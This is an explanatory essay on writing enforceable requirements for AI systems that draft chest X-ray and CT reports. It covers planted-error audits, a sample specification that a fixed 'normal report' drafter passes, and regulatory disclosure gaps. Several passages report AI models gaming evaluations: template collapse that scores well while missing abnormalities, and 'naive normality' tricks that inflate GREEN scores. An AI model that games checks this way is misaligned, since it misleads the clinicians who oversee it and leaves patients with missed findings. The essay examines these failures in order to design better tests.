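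Planted test errors are the only one of these designs that measures the catch rate in daily work. Airport security uses the same method, with software that inserts images of weapons into luggage X-rays. In a radiology department, the software would occasionally swap left and right, add a false finding or delete a true one, and record whether the radiologist corrects the error. It would then reveal the change and restore the text before the radiologist can sign. If 1 in 100 drafts contains a planted error, a department with 3,000 drafts a month would collect 200 planted errors in about seven months. With a measured catch rate of 80%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points.

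The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Radiologists would easily notice a pregnancy in a man's chest report, so a test full of such errors wouldn't measure how well they catch subtle omissions. The best source is the system's own mistakes, which auditors have already found in hidden drafts. A software fault could leave a planted error in a signed report. A cautious hospital can run the test on archived studies instead, though radiologists who know it is a test will probably check more carefully than usual. The hospital should use the results to judge the software and review together. If it uses them to discipline individuals, radiologists will look for ways around the test.

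A review requirement for the emergency department system described earlier could combine several of these designs. The numbers are again illustrative.

Before launch, the manufacturer runs a trial with 4,600 consecutive studies and shows the reporting radiologist the AI draft for a random half of them. Two radiologists then check each signed report against the images without knowing whether a draft was shown. The trial must show, at 95% confidence, that serious errors are no more common in signed reports with drafts than in those without.

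In daily use, the reporting system shows the draft only after the radiologist has recorded whether there is a pneumothorax, a misplaced tube or free air under the diaphragm. The software plants an error in 1 of every 100 drafts, choosing omissions and false statements equally often, and removes it before the report can be signed. After every 100 planted errors of each kind, the lower 95% bound on the catch rate must be at least 60%, so radiologists have to catch about 70 of the 100. The hospital raises this minimum if its own figures for u and d give a higher threshold. If radiologists catch too few errors of either kind, the head of radiology hides all drafts until after signing. This restriction stays in place until a test on archived studies shows that a change to the software or the review process has restored the catch rate.

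## Specifications that look complete but do not constrain the system

A hospital can have a clause on every subject covered so far and still get useless drafts. The invented specification below has eight clauses, several of which resemble wording in the Royal College of Radiologists' draft standards.

1. Every statement in a draft cites a region of the image.
2. The expected calibration error, pooled over all statements, is at most 0.05.
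3. Hospitals use the system only for its labelled purpose.
4. Fewer than 2% of statements are false.
5. After an update, the average report score is no lower than the previous version's.
6. The manufacturer monitors performance appropriately.
7. The manufacturer discloses the system's limitations.
8. A radiologist reviews each draft before signing.

### One normal report for every patient

Suppose a drafter ignores the image and issues the same 12 statements for every patient, including "No pneumothorax", "No pleural effusion" and "Normal heart size". Testers run it on 1,000 studies, which gives 12,000 statements. If 150 of the patients have one abnormality each, and each abnormality makes one statement false, then 150 / 12,000 = 1.25% of statements are false. The drafter therefore meets clause 4 even though it misses every abnormality in the test.

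| Clause | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Image regions | Pass | The same boxes go with the same sentences, for example a box around both lungs for "No pneumothorax" |
| 2. Calibration | Pass | Every statement has a stated confidence of 99%, and 98.75% are right, so the error is 0.0025 |
| 3. Labelled purpose | Pass | The label reads "drafts reports on chest X-rays", and the hospital uses it for those |
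| 4. False statements | Pass | 1.25% |
| 5. Average score | Pass at every update | The text never changes, so its score on the same cases can't fall |
| 6. Monitoring | Pass | The manufacturer counts drafts and server faults each month |
| 7. Limitations | Pass | The manual warns that the software "may not detect all abnormalities" |
| 8. Review | Pass | A radiologist signs every report |

Whether the drafter passes clause 4 depends on how ill the patients are. It fails once 1,000 patients have a total of 240 abnormalities. Corbière and colleagues measured 0.38 errors per report on IU-Xray and 2.53 on MIMIC-CXR for their fixed normal report. At those rates, if each error made one statement false, 3.2% and 21% of the drafter's statements would be false, and it would fail on both collections. But its manufacturer can lower these shares by adding true statements that nobody needs. With 20 statements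 per report, the share on IU-Xray falls to 1.9%, which is enough to pass. Passing on MIMIC-CXR would take 127 statements per report, which a radiologist would surely notice. A limit on errors per report is harder to cheat, because adding true statements doesn't change the number of errors.

Clause 5 could stop the constant drafter from replacing a better one, but only if the better one scores higher. Suppose the original reports cover the same 12 items. GREEN gives the constant drafter 12/12 for a healthy patient and 11/12 for a patient with a missed abnormality, an average of 0.988. A rival that finds all 150 abnormalities but invents one in each of 200 other reports averages 0.983, so clause 5 would prevent the hospital from replacing the constant drafter with this rival.

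Clause 8 protects some patients, but if radiologists catch 80% of the errors, 30 of the 150 abnormalities are still missing from the signed reports. To catch all of them, radiologists would have to read every image themselves, and the draft would save them only the typing.

### Real drafters that come close

Researchers have known for years that a model can score well on report generation without using the image. *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation* (Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori, 2021) compared image-based models with one that never received the image. On IU-Xray, the model without images had a diagnostic accuracy of 0.91, while Show, Attend and Tell, a popular image-based design at the time, had 0.877. When the researchers shuffled Show, Attend and Tell's reports among the patients, its accuracy was 0.862, which was not significantly lower. Those designs are obsolete,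 but the problem has returned in models that generate CT reports.

In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) use "template collapse" for a model's tendency to produce a few generic reports that leave out the patient's abnormalities. They found it in all four existing models they tested on chest CT. They then built CLarGen, in which a classifier first predicts which of 18 abnormalities are present and a language model writes the report from that list and similar past reports. In the table, macro-F1 is the average F1 over the abnormalities, with rare and common ones weighted equally.

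| Model | ROUGE-L (word overlap) | Macro-F1 | Rare abnormalities detected | Common abnormalities detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMF | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0% | 18.7% |
| CT-CHAT | 0.382 | 0.189 | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| HULU-Med | 0.340 | 0.194 | 5.8% | 30.0% |
| CLarGen | 0.298 | 0.486 | 62.8% | 62.2% |
| Reg2RG | 0.245 | 0.185 | 8.8% | 19.5% |

SAMF had the best word overlap but detected none of the rare abnormalities. A hospital that used SAMF and measured clause 5 with ROUGE-L would have to reject CLarGen because it scored lower. These results do not show that CLarGen is safe. Its precision was 0.405, so more than half of the abnormalities it reported were wrong by this measure, and its developers trained the classifier on the same 18 abnormalities that the test counts.

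A model whose output has collapsed can also repeat an abnormal finding. Corbière and colleagues found that CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the patients whose original report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose report did not, so the image had little influence on whether the model reported it.

Developers can also raise a score deliberately. *Exploring the Design Space of 3D MLLMs for CT Report Generation* (2025) describes a step called "naive normality" that raised the average GREEN score of CT reports from 0.392 to 0.470. The gain was by far the largest for the pelvis, from 0.526 to 0.708, which the researchers attribute to the many normal findings in pelvic reports. Another score, RaTEScore, barely changed, and word overlap fell. The researchers call such steps tricks, and a manufacturer under pressure to meet clause 5 has a strong incentive to use them.

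### What is wrong with the eight clauses

Clauses 2, 4 and 5 limit averages, but a single missed pneumothorax can kill a patient. The constant drafter meets clause 2 the same way as the system that gave every statement the same confidence.

Clause 4 limits false statements but not omissions, so the drafter could reduce its false statements to zero by cutting its report to "Chest X-ray of an adult."

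Clauses 6 and 7 use terms that cannot be tested. Nobody can show that monitoring was not "appropriate", and any warning counts as a disclosed limitation. Real documents have the same weakness. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a workflow "robust enough" for the AI analysis to reach the image archive before the radiologist starts reading, and wants the causes of any fall in performance addressed "in an expedient manner". The first could become a requirement by specifying, for example, that the analysis must arrive before the radiologist opens the study in at least 99 of 100 cases, and the second by setting a deadline in days.

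The clauses do not specify which patients the test should cover. With 150 abnormalities in 1,000 studies, the test set resembles the patients at a screening clinic, so passing the test reveals little about how the system would perform in an emergency department. The clauses also do not define the correct findings against which the drafts are checked. If testers use signed reports that radiologists edited from the drafts, and the radiologists caught only half of the errors, the measured share of false statements is 0.6% instead of 1.25%.

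Clauses 3 and 8 place duties on the hospital and its radiologists, so the drafting software meets them however bad its reports are. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft also leaves medicolegal responsibility for the interpretation with the radiologist, whether or not AI was involved, and asks doctors to be "mindful" of an algorithm's limitations. That is a reasonable rule of professional conduct, but it doesn't limit the software's errors.

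Finally, the specification sets no consequence for a breach. If the share of false statements rose to 5%, the hospital would know that the system had broken clause 4, but the system would keep running.

### What manufacturers disclose

Clause 7 has a counterpart in the United States, where the FDA publishes a summary for each device it clears. Researchers have audited these summaries, which mostly concern detection software and imaging equipment rather than systems that draft reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023, 77% of them in radiology.

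| Information in the public summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 28.2% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Potential risks to health | 6.1% |

The figures for sensitivity are low partly because the list includes products, such as PET scanners, that don't make a diagnosis. The decline in safety reporting is harder to justify. Safety assessment results were reported for 13.4% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 36.8% of earlier ones, although efficacy was reported more often for the newer devices. Manufacturers recalled two of the listed devices partly because their images could appear flipped, which is one cause of wrong-side errors.

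Newer summaries are not much more informative. The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and only 16.7% reported a change plan agreed in advance.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles: fairness, universality (whether the device works at other sites), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. They excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence. Of the remaining 519, 24.7% gave no evidence on any principle, and none covered all six. Radiology did no better than other fields. If the excluded summaries are counted, the share with no evidence on any principle rises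 to about 65%. The share of analysed summaries with evidence on usability, which for a drafting system would include how radiologists work with the drafts, fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025.

Evidence that patients benefit is even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the devices to a registered trial, including three of the 1,059 radiology devices. They found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they will have missed some that manufacturers or hospitals ran separately.

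Japan's public documents have similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the documents for 20 approved products gave the nationality or ethnicity, sex and age of the test patients, and those for 16 products gave only the number of cases. Two of the products that manufacturers tested on patients with COVID-19 had a specificity of 37.1%, so they flagged nearly two-thirds of the patients without the disease. Disclosure lets a hospital see this figure and decline to buy, but it sets no limit on how poorly a product may perform.

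The FDA receives far more than it publishes, so a brief summary doesn't prove that the testing was limited. But a hospital can't base a limit on evidence it hasn't seen, so it should ask for the full test results before signing the contract and treat a refusal as a reason not to buy.

### Equal on the test, different in use

Even a fully disclosed test can fail to separate a good model from a bad one. Machine-learning researchers call the cause underspecification, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave it its standard account. Training looks for a model f with a low average loss on cases from the same source as the training data,

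R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is the input, Y the right answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same R. Developers then get one of them more or less by chance, and the models may behave very differently on other patients.

Suppose model A has learned to detect pneumothorax by recognising the edge of the collapsed lung, while model B has learned to detect it by recognising the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In a hypothetical test set, 90 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain, and both models raise equally few false alarms.

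| Patients with a pneumothorax | Found by model A | Found by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 90 with a drain | 81 | 90 |
| Test set, 10 without a drain | 9 | 0 |
| Test set, all 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Emergency department, 100 without a drain | 90 | 0 |

Models A and B both have a sensitivity of 90% on the test, but model B is useless for the patients who need it most. This differs from the familiar problem of a new hospital with harder cases, where both models would get worse by about the same amount.

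D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. In every field, models with equal test performance differed on more demanding tests. These models are older than today's drafting systems, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the reasoning still applies whenever a manufacturer retrains a model. An unchanged average score, which is all clause 5 requires, does not show that the new model relies on the same evidence in the image as the old one.

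The remedy is a set of stress tests, of which D'Amour and colleagues describe three types. Testers can report results for separate groups, such as patients without a drain. They can change the source of the images, for instance by using a different scanner. They can also alter one thing in a single case and check whether the output changes as it should, as in the image swaps for grounding. D'Amour and colleagues add that training a model to pass such tests need not lower its ordinary test score. If that also holds for drafting, a manufacturer cannot excuse a failed stress test by claiming that passing it would have reduced accuracy.

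Changes to the software around a model can also raise its accuracy without making it safer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. The study defines high-risk errors as wrong answers that a radiologist had labelled as potentially leading to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. It defines dangerous overconfidence as making a high-risk error and mostly repeating it when asked again.

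| What the model received with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As many retrieved passages as it could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A summary from a search in several steps | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
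| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Replacing the single search with the multi-step search raised accuracy by about two points, so a manufacturer could ship this update under clause 5. But high-risk errors rose slightly, and dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. One safety measure improved, as answers that contradicted the clinician's explanation fell from 11.7% to 9.0%. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but increased dangerous overconfidence by almost half.

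The study's title somewhat overstates its results. Accuracy and safety improved together in most conditions, and multi-step search is the clearest exception. The clinicians also knew the right answer when they wrote their explanations, so no hospital could reproduce the best two rows. The models answered written questions and saw no images, so the percentages don't apply to draft reports. But in draft reports too, an average can improve while the most dangerous errors become more common.

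The errors were also concentrated in certain questions. Without any added text, more than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and all 34 got the same question wrong. A manufacturer that finds such cases for its drafting system should keep them in a separate test that every new version must pass.

### The eight clauses rewritten

The rewritten clauses all cover draft reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults in the emergency department. For every clause, two radiologists establish the findings from the images without seeing the drafts. The manufacturer tests the system before launch and after every change. The system meets a limit on an error rate only if the 95% bound on that rate is within the limit. If the system fails any clause, the head of radiology switches off drafting the same day and keeps it off until the system passes. The numbers are illustrative.

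| Rewritten clause | The constant drafter |
|---|---|
| 1. Testers replace 300 images with others in which a chosen finding has appeared or disappeared. The drafts follow the change at least 90% as often as radiologists do. | Fails, because no draft changes |
| 2. Stated confidence matches accuracy for each listed finding, on 300 statements that it is present and 300 that it is absent. | Fails, because it never states that a finding is present |
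| 3. The software drafts only if the records show an adult, a frontal view and a referral from the emergency department, and it mentions only findings that the manufacturer has tested. | Passes |
| 4. At most 2% of the reported abnormalities lack support in the images, and the drafts omit at most 5% of the abnormalities that matter for treatment. | Fails, because it omits all of them |
| 5. On 600 fixed cases, a new version makes no more significant errors than the old one, and significantly fewer than a fixed normal report. | Fails, because it is a fixed normal report |
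| 6. Each month the hospital audits 50 random drafts that it hid from the reporting radiologist. Four or more with a serious error count as a failure. | Fails sooner or later |
| 7. With each draft, the image archive shows how many test patients had each finding and how many of those the system detected. | Passes, by displaying "0 of 60" for pneumothorax |
| 8. Radiologists catch at least 60% of planted errors, with omissions and false statements counted separately. | May pass, because the clause tests the radiologists |

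The drafter can still pass three clauses, but failing any one is enough to switch it off. Clauses 1, 2, 4 and 5 stop it before launch, which matters because the monthly audit might take several months to do so. If all 150 abnormalities in 1,000 studies are serious, the audit has a 95% chance of stopping the drafter in the first month. If only a third are serious, the chance is 24% a month, and the audit takes about four months on average to stop it.

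The comparison with a fixed report in clause 5 is harder to pass than it looks. Corbière and colleagues tested ten chest X-ray models on three collections, and the model made significantly fewer significant errors than the fixed text in only 6 of the 30 combinations. A model beats that text only if it reports more real abnormalities than false ones.

Before signing a contract, hospitals can test a specification without using any AI by checking whether other useless drafters would pass it. A drafter that reports every listed abnormality in every patient omits nothing, but fails the first half of clause 4. A drafter that refuses every study makes no false statements, so clause 4 has to count a missing draft as omitting every finding in the study. A drafter that copies the patient's last signed report would do well on a ward where patients have daily X-rays and little changes overnight. Clause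 1 catches it if the testers leave the old reports in place when they swap the image.

### The case against tighter clauses

Some duties cannot be reduced to numbers. No threshold can settle in advance whether a strange error is a one-off or the start of a pattern, or what to tell a patient harmed by a wrong report. But a clause without a number can still be testable. In draft guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists wants trainees to read an image before they see the AI's marks, and recommends putting the marks on a layer that trainees can switch off. An inspector can quickly check for that switch. However, the draft also accepts images with the marks permanently burned in, so a vendor can comply without providing the switch, even though the College warns that nobody can "unsee" such marks.

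Requirements on process are also useful in themselves. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University, report that health systems have no widely adopted procedures for patient safety in the use of clinical AI, and that it is often unclear who is accountable for a given tool. They recommend a named owner for each tool, a way to report serious events to senior leaders, and a plan for pausing or withdrawing the tool in an emergency. They also want the people who oversee a tool to be different, where possible, from those who introduced it. A person with the authority to switch the system off can act on the first report of a fault that nobody foresaw, which limits on known errors do little to prevent.

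However, the constant drafter could operate under all of these procedures for years if nobody measured omissions. Process requirements should accompany the limits but cannot replace them. They also need their own tests. For example, a hospital could ask the night shift, without warning, to switch off drafting, and measure how long the staff take to do it.

The most serious objection to tight limits is that they can make a system worse. A strict limit on fabrications can lead to more omissions, as in Wang and Li's voting test, and strict limits on both can lead to refusals. A specification therefore has to limit fabrications, omissions and refusals together, and a hospital should first check that an existing system can meet all three limits. If none can, the specification amounts to a ban on AI drafting, which may be the right decision but should be made deliberately.

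Small tests make this worse, because they can reject good systems. Under the requirement for new versions given earlier, the drafts must report a dangerous finding in all 60 of 60 confirmed cases. A system that detects 99% of such cases has a 55% chance of passing (0.99⁶⁰). If the list has ten dangerous findings, the chance of passing all ten tests is 0.2%. The manufacturer's easiest way to pass is to take findings off the list, and the software would then no longer report abnormalities that it detects very well.

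A larger test avoids this without lowering the standard. With 400 confirmed cases of each finding, the system can miss 12 and the test will still show, at 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 5%. A system that detects 99% of cases would almost always pass on all ten findings. This takes 4,000 confirmed cases instead of 600. A manufacturer with many customers can collect that many, but a single department can't, so the hospital would have to rely on the manufacturer's results for rare findings. It would save its own tests for faults that only show up locally, such as missing images or errors caused by a new scanner.
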